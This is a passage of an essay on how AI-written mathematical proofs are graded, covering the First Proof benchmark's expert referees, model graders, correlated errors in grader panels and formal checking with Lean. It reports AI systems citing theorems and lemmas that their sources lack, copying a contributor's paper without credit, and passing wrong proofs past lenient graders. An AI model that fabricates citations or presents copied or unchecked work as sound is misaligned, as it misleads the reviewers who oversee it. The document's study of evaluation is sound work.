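In February 2026 the organizers posted ten problems from their own research whose solutions they had not published. For a week, anyone could try the problems with any AI system. The organizers then released their solutions, but they had no funding and no formal grading process, only a message board where mathematicians could discuss the attempts. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that some attempts were nearly impossible to vet. It was also sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done alone.

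OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems by a strong unreleased model, which had received some human help. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days later, at least five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct, based on feedback from experts. For at least a few days, the company had also thought that the model's wrong proof for problem 2 was probably correct. It changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and further analysis by outsiders.

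### Thirty referees at Harvard

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure. The organizers collected new problems from mathematicians in many fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages, and had another expert check each proof. The contributors then tried their problems on several leading models, with a time limit of 30 minutes. Those models solved none of the ten problems the organizers kept.

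The organizers ran four systems themselves, for up to 24 hours each, with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check and improve its work.

Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days in June to grade the solutions. The organizers hid the systems' identities behind animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees. The referees could ask each other mathematical questions, but each had to reach an independent judgment. An editorial board then read their reports and chose one of four verdicts:

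- essentially flawless, if the referees' only objections were stylistic
- minor revisions, if there were a few errors that are easy to correct
- major revisions, if fixing a flaw would take significant work
- reject, if it wasn't clear that anyone could save the approach.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
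| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The first two verdicts counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering problem 6. The Princeton team reported that technical faults also corrupted parts of its run. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, describes this as the first test in which mathematicians formally graded solutions to research-level problems that were not in the training data.

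Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organizers told them to imagine that a mathematician in the field had corrected the error. If a referee would trust the correction without checking it, the revision was minor.

The organizers also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations, so this verdict covers very different solutions. On problem 2, ProofCouncil followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem, almost line by line in places, and reused his labels without citing him. The organizers thought a journal would probably reject a human author for this immediately, but the solution passed because the mathematics was sound.

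### Borderline verdicts

Problem 3 shows how much judgment a pass could require. It starts with non-negative weights that add up to 1, each kept independently with probability p. The problem is to find every value of p for which the kept weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The value 0.6 fails because, with two weights of 0.5, the total reaches 0.6 only when both are kept, which has a probability of 0.36.

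The contributors had only a partial answer. They had proved that every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works, and they suspected that extending this to 1/3 might be about as hard as proving a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil missed their result but proved that p = 1/k works for every positive whole number k, that p = 2/k works for k of 6 or more, and that no value between 1/3 and 1 works other than 1/2. The result for 2/k appears to be new.

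All three referees recommended minor revisions, so ProofCouncil passed with an incomplete answer that barely overlapped with the contributors' own incomplete answer. A grader that only compared the two answers could easily have failed ProofCouncil. The UCLA system and ChatGPT attempted more, but both relied on lemmas that their cited sources didn't contain. The referees rejected both solutions and constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas.

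The referees debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 or ask for major revisions. The solution relied on a supposedly known fact, but one of the two citations for it covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time on this "fact" and decided that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. The editors rejected the solution. On problem 10, all three referees recommended major revisions for ChatGPT's solution, though one placed it between major revisions and rejection.

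Neither of these decisions affected the number of passes, but other close calls could have. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* calls the passing threshold "somewhat murky" and gives ProofCouncil six or seven out of ten and ChatGPT four or five. The published verdicts give them six and five. But in October, First Proof described ProofCouncil's new score of nine as two more than before, which implies that it had scored seven in June. The extra point is presumably for problem 6, since the organizers thought ProofCouncil might well have solved it without the technical fault.

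### Making wrong proofs cost points

The third batch, in October 2026, allowed human proofs of up to twelve pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so plagiarism and small mathematical errors no longer fell into the same category. The scores ran from −1 to 1. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 and that an unanswered problem scored 0.

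First Proof introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. In June, without them, a system lost nothing by submitting a proof there was little reason to believe. If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, submitting a proof with a 30% chance of being correct loses 0.4 points on average. Under that rule, a system should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

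The rule could also save the referees a lot of work, since they rejected 19 of the 39 solutions in June. But a system can benefit from it only if it judges its own proofs well. Anthropic's harness, Siege, left five of the ten problems unanswered. Humanize, a harness built on the open model Kimi K3, made major errors in every solution it submitted.

ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra, running without a harness, solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and GPT-6 Astra cost $36.

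The separate scores revealed weaknesses that a single verdict would not have shown. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

These results are weak evidence of how much the systems had improved since June. OpenAI's entry went from five correct solutions to seven, but that difference is less than one standard error if we treat each set of problems as a random sample. The two sets may also have differed in difficulty.

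### Experts who already have an answer

In both formal batches, the referees graded problems that were at the frontier for models but that people had already solved, apart from the unsettled part of problem 3. The June reports often compare a system's solution with the contributor's. For example, one referee wrote that ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 4 had some of the contributor's ideas but not the most novel one.

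Having a correct proof at hand made grading much easier. The contributors of problem 6 had spent four or five months on it and related work, and those of problem 5 had spent four or five weeks. The June referees spent 60 working days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half per solution, even with two or three people reading each one. For people with a correct proof, premise 2 is clearly false on problems like these.

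But the referees also judged a proof that differed from the reference. Problem 5 is whether a certain random process can have more than one stable long-run distribution. ProofCouncil proved that it can't, using a different method from the contributors' and establishing a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Model graders can struggle with unusual proofs like this one even when they have a reference, as ProofAutoGrader did.

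ChatGPT's solution to problem 5 contained an error that the organizers thought a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint. It cited a theorem as holding everywhere, when the theorem holds only "almost everywhere", meaning with possible exceptions on a set of probability zero. This difference was the problem's main difficulty. All three referees recommended rejection.

An expert can also reject a proof without knowing whether its claims are true. The referees of ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 believed the disputed "fact" but rejected the solution for not proving it. On problem 3, ChatGPT relied on a lemma closely related to an open conjecture. The referees couldn't have settled that conjecture in two days, but they didn't need to, because an author has to justify every step. This convention lets experts grade some work that goes beyond what anyone knows. It helps less in grading a business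 plan, which always depends on claims nobody can prove.

### The price of an expert's verdict

Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task." The June solutions tended to pass quickly over the hardest steps and explain routine ones in meticulous detail. One solution, by the UCLA system, explained why (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Referees therefore had a lot to read before they reached the part that mattered.

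Grading now costs far more than solving. If a day of an expert's time were worth $500, the October session would have cost $30,000, or at least $600 per solution. GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost $3.60 each to produce. Adding a model grader would save only part of the grading cost, because a grader no better than the candidate can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

An AI company could easily pay $30,000, but it may have trouble finding the experts. The organizers needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each problem. Some fields are so small that the best referees may have a personal stake in the work. One referee on problem 2 was evidently Schwartz himself, who found it "pretty shocking" that the UCLA system had cited other papers but not his.

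Good organization can make expert grading quick. Reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American, and First Proof cut this to two days by bringing the referees together. Finding new problems takes longer. The organizers spent March to May finding the second batch, and the leading models can change in that time.

#### Testing the next model

A developer can run each new model on last year's multiple-choice test within minutes, but can't call back thirty mathematicians each time. Jiang and colleagues, who include several builders of UCLA's June system, later ran a new harness called Ansatz on the June problems and report that it passed all ten. The referees had passed five of the older system's solutions.

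However, a model graded Ansatz. The grader accepted complete solutions to nine problems, and the team also counted a partial result on the tenth as a pass. Some of the gain may be real, because the harness had changed and some of its searches had continued for longer, but a lenient grader may also account for some of it. Jiang and colleagues distinguish these outcomes from expert validation, and only new expert grading could show how far the experts' verdicts would differ from the model's.

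First Proof keeps its test fresh by collecting new problems for every batch, and the next batch is due in January 2027. This makes scores from different batches hard to compare, but verdicts from earlier batches can still be useful for testing model graders, as in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026).

#### Errors that experts miss

Polished writing could mislead experts as well as models. In June the referees caught several failed solutions that looked convincing. For problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. The referees also rejected a ChatGPT solution to problem 8 that was generally clear but left out the crucial step.

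These are only the errors that the referees found. An error that every referee missed would appear in the results as a pass. One of the referees who passed the UCLA system's solution to problem 6 warned that the solution was quite difficult to check line by line. The organizers could estimate how often referees miss errors by planting errors in correct proofs, as Ospanov and colleagues did for model graders.

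#### More proofs than anyone can read

In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers with results on 372 mathematical problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas, but only "if and when" they understand them. At the pace of First Proof's June referees, reading one solution to each problem would take about 570 working days. Many of these papers are probably also harder to read than First Proof's solutions, which were limited to twelve pages in June and answered questions that the contributors understood well.

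More referees would help with the volume but not with proofs that no expert can follow. Under First Proof's rule, a comprehensible solution was protected from a poor grade for bad writing, but an incomprehensible one was not. One referee wrote that hardly anyone outside a small group of specialists could understand ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 10. If a system writes a correct proof that even the specialists can't understand, they have no good reason to pass it, and human graders will wrongly fail it.

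### How often experts agree

According to the editors' summaries, the June referees' recommendations were unanimous for more than half of the 39 solutions. But the referees worked in the same building and sometimes debated a solution, so we don't know how often they would have agreed independently.

For IMProofBench, a collection of research-level proof problems, two people graded some of the same solutions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. If each grader found faulty logic in half of the solutions, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 66.7% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.33.

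This difference isn't surprising, because a final result is usually right or wrong, while every proof leaves some steps to the reader and experts differ in how much they will fill in. A specialist may regard a missing argument as routine where another mathematician sees a serious gap. First Proof's referees had the same difficulty separating minor revisions from major ones.

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) compares an automated grader with human experts on professional work from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

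The automated grader therefore seems almost as good as an expert. But a grader could score higher than 71%, because each expert has individual quirks that a good grader could avoid.

### What disagreement hides

Suppose each verdict is a choice between two pieces of work, with no ties. On every task, each expert independently has the same probability, s, of choosing the one that most experts prefer. Two experts agree if both choose it or neither does:

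agreement = s² + (1 − s)²

If two experts agree 71% of the time, about 82% of experts prefer the more popular work. The best a grader can do is choose that work every time, which would match a randomly chosen expert about 82% of the time.

The limit is lower if the experts' disagreement is concentrated on certain tasks. Suppose all experts agree on 42% of the tasks and split evenly on the other 58%. Two experts still agree 71% of the time, because they agree by chance on half of the split tasks. But any choice on those tasks matches only half the experts, so no grader can score more than 71% overall.

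These are the two extremes, and the same calculation gives a range for each of the other agreement rates:

| What the experts judged | Agreement between two experts | Best possible agreement with one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Final results (IMProofBench) | 93.7% | 94% to 97% |
| Professional work (GDPval) | 71% | 71% to 82% |
| Faulty logic (IMProofBench) | 66.7% | 67% to 79% |

Ignoring ties, GDPval's grader is therefore between 5 and 16 points below the best possible score. We can't narrow that range without knowing how the disagreement is spread across tasks. If a developer improved the grader until it matched the experts 71% of the time, it might have reached the best possible score, or it might still be up to 11 points below it.

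High agreement with experts also doesn't show that a grader is right. Suppose experts grade 100 proofs correctly except for 10 wrong ones, which they all pass because the proofs are well written. A perfect grader would agree with the experts on only 90 proofs, while one that copied their mistakes would agree on all 100. A developer who used the experts' labels to choose between these graders would pick the worse one. The circle of validation therefore also arises when the unreliable verdicts come from people.

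Combining several experts' verdicts can raise the limit. If each expert is right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three experts is right about 91% of the time and the majority of five about 96%. These panels require three or five times as much expert labor and still aren't accurate enough to show that a grader is right 99% of the time. Adding experts helps less if they tend to miss the same errors. If they disagree because they want different things from a report, a larger panel only gives a better estimate of which preference is more common.

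Mathematicians can often settle a disagreement without a vote, because one of them can point to the exact step that fails. Once the referees of problem 3 wrote down a counterexample to the UCLA system's lemma, it no longer mattered how many experts had believed the lemma. Professionals who disagree about which of two reports is better can also explain their reasons, but they can seldom prove each other wrong.

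## Stronger graders and panels of graders

Experts are scarce, but a strong language model can grade a weaker model's proofs at any hour for less than a dollar each. Premise 3 is false when the candidate model is small or old, because a stronger grader is available.

Using a stronger model as the grader always leaves out the strongest model available, which is usually the one people most want to grade. They can grade it this way only after a better model appears. A weaker model is a poor substitute, since Kim and colleagues found that graders tend to underrate candidates stronger than themselves.

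To get a stronger grader, a developer could wait for a better model, give the grader more resources than the candidate had, or use a model it hasn't released. All three approaches depend on stronger models grading well, which researchers have tested on university-level and research-level proofs.

### How well strong models grade hard proofs

For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading five models' proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. Seven models then graded the same proofs, using marking schemes the experts had refined. One grader, GPT-5.2 Pro, was newer than all five models that wrote the proofs.

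GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, though its overall pass rate of 74.1% was close to their 67.7%. Out of every 100 proofs, it passed about 12 that the experts had failed and failed about 6 that they had passed, so its false negatives offset about half of its false positives in the overall rate. These rates imply a kappa of about 0.56 between GPT-5.2 Pro and the experts. The most lenient grader, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

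Some of these false positives are mild. The experts gave 0.75 out of 1 to a proof with one small error that didn't affect the rest, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass. Others are serious. One proof assumed what it was meant to show, that a function leaves every rational number unchanged, and all seven graders missed the circular step. Another attempt consisted of the theorem and half a sentence about how the argument would go. Five graders gave it between 0.5 and 0.75, although the experts gave such fragments 0.

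The prompt may have made the graders worse. It required the score before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before answering had to score the proof without first working through it.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests graders on a harder task, judging proofs without a marking scheme or a correct proof for reference. Its VerifierBench contains 888 model-written proofs for problems from university courses and doctoral exams, each with an expert's verdict and analysis. The team favored proofs on which a smaller grader gave inconsistent verdicts, so the set is harder to grade than a random sample.

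Each grader's score is its balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs it passes and the share of wrong proofs it fails. Tossing a coin would score 50 out of 100. In a stricter version, the grader must also give a correct reason for its verdict.

| Grader | Right proofs passed | Wrong proofs failed | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1 with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
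| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 passed 62% of the wrong proofs. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 71% of them but gave an adequate reason for only 56%. Someone who uses a bad reason to repair a proof may fix a harmless step and leave the real error in place.

The strongest solvers weren't clearly the best graders. Kong and colleagues compared the two abilities in eleven models on 31 exam problems. Better solvers rejected more of the incorrect proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they also tended to reject more of the correct ones, so the correlation between solving and balanced F1 was only 0.21. GPT-5.5 solved the most problems but rejected 47% of the correct proofs, often because it treated a conventional omission as a gap. Eleven models is a small sample,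 and a trained grader model, not a person, marked the models' solutions. Still, choosing the best solver as a grader may make grading stricter without making it more accurate.

A grader may also not need to be strong if it has a correct proof to compare with. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested cheap and expensive graders on 200 olympiad proofs, supplying a correct proof for each. Human graders had failed 71.5% of the 200 proofs.

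| Grader | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa | Cost of 200 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Majority vote of the three cheap models | 85.5% | 0.67 | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default setting) | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Fails everything | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

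The sample is too small to rank the top five. Although gpt-oss 120b averaged only 85.1% over four runs, it was clearly competitive with Claude Opus 4.7 at about a hundredth of the price. Grayzel contrasts this result with an earlier study in which graders had no correct proof and the cheap ones were about 10% less accurate than the best. A stronger grader therefore seems to help most on tasks that nobody has solved, but it is also hardest to find one for those tasks.

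Newer models have graded research-level work. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, collected 137 proofs from a public contest in number theory and had Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna label each one correct, partial or seriously flawed. Together the three models agreed with the human verdicts 66% of the time (kappa 0.50), compared with 39% for always choosing the most common verdict.

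These graders were much less lenient than those in QEDBench. They accepted only about 12% of the proofs that people had judged partial or flawed, but they marked down 28% of the correct ones. None of the three is its developer's strongest model, so GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 might do better. Only one person judged each proof, with help from AI-written summaries and OpenAI's Codex. If these tools influenced the person's judgment, the agreement rates may be too high.

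### Waiting for a better model

A developer can store a candidate model's proofs and regrade them when a stronger model comes out. This takes little effort and can show how bad the old grades were. But suppose a company releases a model in March because a grader passed most of its proofs, and in September a better grader marks a quarter of those proofs wrong. That result comes six months too late to inform the release decision, and the company still needs a reason to believe the new grades.

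Regrading works only if a grader suited to new models can still judge old work. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* with trained graders, which are models trained further on answers with known verdicts. The questions were olympiad-style mathematics problems with known final answers. Four weaker models, mostly older, solved 17% to 26% of them, and five stronger ones solved 42% to 50%.

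The team trained three small models as graders with each of three training methods, on either weaker or stronger models' answers. Each grader then had to pick the right answer from two written by the same model. All nine graders trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on stronger models' answers improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. It changed accuracy on weaker models' answers by between −3.3 and +2.1 points, so regrading old work with a newer grader seems fairly safe.

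The drop on stronger models' answers may partly reflect harder questions. The test included a question only if a model had answered it both correctly and incorrectly, and stronger models do that on harder questions. This doesn't affect the gains from retraining, because the team measured them on the same pairs.

But retraining requires correct verdicts on the new candidate's answers. Singh and colleagues could get them by checking final answers, whereas a developer with a frontier candidate faces the circle of validation again. In some cases, new questions were a bigger problem than new candidates, with accuracy up to 10.2 points lower on questions absent from the training data. A grader of frontier work has to handle new candidates and new questions at the same time.

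Kong and colleagues trained a model to grade proofs much better than its solving ability would suggest. They started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which solved 27% of their undergraduate problems, compared with 64.5% for GPT-5.5. They trained it on about 2,000 proofs with expert annotations and about 1,200 repaired proofs, rewarding correct reasons as well as correct verdicts. On 94 proofs it hadn't seen, the trained model's balanced F1 was 79.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5.

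This is good evidence against premise 2, because the trained grader was far worse at solving the problems than the model it beat at grading. But the problems may have appeared in its training data with other proofs, and the graders in Singh and colleagues' study did better on familiar questions. Nobody knows how long the trained grader's advantage would last as candidates improve.

### More time, tools or attempts

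A developer can also make a grader stronger by giving it more resources. The candidate might get ten minutes to write a proof, while a copy of the same model gets ten hours to check it and can run programs and look up the cited papers. This is a sensible way to grade a version of a model that runs quickly on little compute. For frontier models, it only postpones the problem, because the developer can give the candidate ten hours too, and the grader then needs even longer to keep its advantage.

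Grading a proof several times helps when the grader's errors are random. If a grader detects a false lemma on 30% of its readings, eight independent readings would all miss it only 6% of the time (0.7⁸). But if the grader systematically judges the lemma to be true, more readings won't help.

Kong and colleagues' trained grader shows both kinds of error. In a single reading, it passed 81% of the right proofs and 23% of the wrong ones. The team then accepted a proof only if all eight readings passed it. If the readings had been independent, only 19% of the right proofs and fewer than 1 in 100,000 wrong ones would have passed. Instead, 79% of the right proofs and 15% of the wrong ones passed. This raised the balanced F1 from 79.1 to 82.1, but about two thirds of the wrong proofs that one reading would pass still passed all eight.

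Combining several attempts helps more when the grader is noisy. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a small Nemotron model graded 90 proofs with marking schemes, and its grades correlated with human grades at 0.56. The average of five attempts reached 0.73, close to the 0.77 that Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved in one attempt. By contrast, Ospanov and colleagues found that a majority vote of 16 attempts improved weighted kappa by only about 5% over a single attempt, partly because they had set the models to vary little between attempts.

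Consistent grades can also be misleading, because a grader that fails every submission is consistent whether or not it is right. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grade each submission four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent on the later decisions, partly because no submission had met its earlier requirements.

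Tools can help a grader more than rereading because they give it new information. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes graders that run code, inspect files and search for sources before judging. The gains were uneven in its comparison of five such systems, but the tests mostly measured agreement with people's preferences, which may not require much evidence.

Sorani and colleagues' experiment shows a similar contrast. Many contestants had submitted code to support their proofs. The team's procedure runs the code, has a model summarize the proof and the code separately, and lists conflicts between the summaries. With this material, the graders' kappa on the code rose from 0.26 to 0.39, but their kappa on the written proofs fell from 0.50 to 0.46. The graders accepted fewer bad proofs but marked down 36% of the correct ones, up from 28%. The team didn't test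 the steps separately, so we can't be sure running the code made the difference.

### Using an unreleased model

A company may have an unreleased model that is stronger than any it has released. If it uses that model to grade its public one, premise 3 is false inside the company. But the unreleased model has no stronger grader, and the company probably cares more about that model's abilities than about the public model's.

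Outsiders, by contrast, can't run the grader, and they have reason to expect its grades to be too high. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated weaker models, especially those built by the same company as the grader. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that graders favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. An unreleased successor may well be the model most closely related to the candidate, and its developer benefits from high grades.

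An outside body could still check the grades without access to the grader. The company would publish every proof and verdict, and the outside body would choose a random sample of proofs for experts to label. The company would have to fix its verdicts before it knew which proofs were in the sample. The outside body could then use the experts' labels to estimate how often the grader was wrong on this candidate's work and to correct the average score.

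The grader's reasons are also useful, mainly when it rejects a proof, because checking an alleged error is much easier than checking a whole proof.

An auditor with private access could go further and send the grader secret proofs with planted errors. This would catch a careless grader, but it wouldn't show how well the grader detects errors that only a frontier candidate makes, because the auditor has to think of the planted errors first. OpenAI was at first confident in its unreleased model's wrong First Proof solution, which is a reason for caution.

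### Panels and shared errors

If no single grader is good enough, a developer can combine several. Suppose three graders are each wrong about 20 of 100 proofs, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³) and exactly two are wrong 9.6% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8), so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one grader. If all three are wrong about the same 20 proofs, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, no better than one grader. The panel does worse than one grader if every misgraded proof is misgraded by exactly two of the three, because their 60 errors then make the majority wrong about 30 proofs.

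Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent real graders are. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 items, and the correct verdict was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli summarizes the panel by its number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. The panel counts as n votes if r is 0 and as one vote if r is 1. The measured r was 0.39, so nine graders counted as 2.2 votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would count as no more than 2.6 votes.

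The panel of nine graders was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated that nine graders with the same individual error patterns but independent votes would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine graders were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their votes had been independent. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between 72% and 94%.

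The best single grader did about as well as the panel on this task and better on two related ones, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But Kohli needed the correct verdicts to know which grader was best. Without those verdicts, a developer could easily pick a bad grader, and the least accurate of the nine was right only 64% of the time. A panel offers some protection against that mistake.

Mixing model families in a panel helps, but graders from different families still make correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as graders to check labels for online shopping. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between graders from the same family and 0.34 between graders from different families. Because of these correlations, the 21 graders were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, although the panel still beat each of its members. Adding a model from a new family helped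 more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

Neither task resembles grading a proof. People also disagree on many of Kohli's items, so some of the "shared errors" may be reasonable readings. There is less evidence from proofs, and it is mixed. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, averaging the grades from Nemotron and two Gemini models raised the correlation with human grades above 0.8, higher than any of them reached alone. In Grayzel's study, the majority vote of three cheap models didn't beat the best of them.

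Grayzel found that the voting rule matters more for the kind of error than for the number of errors. On 1,000 proofs, the three cheap models gave these results:

| Rule for passing a proof | Passed proofs that were right | Right proofs that passed | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three pass it | 74% | 91% | 0.71 |
| All three pass it | 86% | 78% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash alone | 82% | 81% | 0.72 |

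With either rule, the panel is about as accurate overall as DeepSeek alone.

Shared errors can also make a grader look more accurate in an audit than it is. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) write that checking open-ended proofs reliably takes the strongest models and costs too much at scale. They therefore used problems with known final answers and had gpt-oss 120b check the solutions. To audit it, they compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's on 200 solutions and had people settle the disagreements. By this measure, gpt-oss 120b was right 93.5% of the time. But if both models passed the same wrong solution, the audit counted the verdict as correct because the models agreed.

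Kim and colleagues and *Great Models Think Alike* both found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so panels of frontier models are likely to be the least independent. A developer who wants an accurate panel will choose the strongest models, which are also the most likely to be wrong together. The seven graders in QEDBench came from seven model families, yet no voting rule would have caught the circular proof.

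## Tasks where checking is easier than solving

All seven graders in QEDBench missed the step where a proof assumed its own conclusion. A proof checker, which is a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language, would have rejected that step. Such a program can verify proofs it could never have found, so Premise 2 is false for any proof that someone can write in a formal language.

### How a proof checker works

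Lean is the most popular of these languages among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Its library, Mathlib, contains a large body of verified mathematics that new proofs can build on.

Lean's home page has a short proof that every whole number larger than 1 has a prime factor. It comes in three parts:

1. A definition. A number n is prime if it is larger than 1 and no k with 1 < k < n divides it.
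2. A statement. For every n larger than 1, there is a prime that divides n.
3. A proof. If n is prime, it divides itself. If it isn't, some k between 1 and n divides it. By the same theorem, some prime p divides k, so p also divides n.

A small program called the kernel then checks the proof. Each step applies a rule to facts that are already available, and the kernel confirms that the rule gives the claimed result. The last step above needs the rule that if p divides k and k divides n, then p divides n. It also needs the facts that p divides k and that k divides n. If either fact is missing, the kernel rejects the proof.

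Although it resembles the mistake in QEDBench, this proof can use the theorem to prove the theorem because k is always smaller than n, so the process has to end. Starting from 12, it might go to 6 and then to 3, which is prime. Lean would reject the proof if it applied the theorem to n itself.

The kernel doesn't have to find any of these steps. People usually leave the small ones to search programs. As Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*, nobody has to trust those programs, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Nobody has to trust a language model either. If it submits a thousand wrong proofs, the only loss is the time it takes to reject them.

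Checking a formal proof usually takes little time. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that one kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

The circle of validation is also a much smaller problem for a kernel than for a model grader. A hard proof may be far longer than an easy one, but it consists of the same kinds of steps, so a kernel's record on familiar theorems is good evidence that it will check proofs of new ones correctly.

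Kernels have bugs, and in 2026 AI agents became very good at finding them. Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels, so that a user can check a proof with all of them. Together the kernels form a panel of graders, but they are less likely to fail together than a panel of language models. Kernels fail because of programming mistakes, and separate teams using different programming languages are unlikely to make the same ones.

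One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The official kernel checked that proof, so the checking is still slightly circular. In November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to recheck an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

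### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all written by an unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean for mathematicians.

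The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

Lean's kernel would have caught this error, because a step that needs x fails with −x. The kernel's checking of each step is a much better reason to trust a checked proof than the three withdrawals, which are weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. One error caused all three, and more than half of the papers had no code, so the error could easily have occurred in papers without code by chance.

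In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 14 other manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics. Four days after the release, they noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

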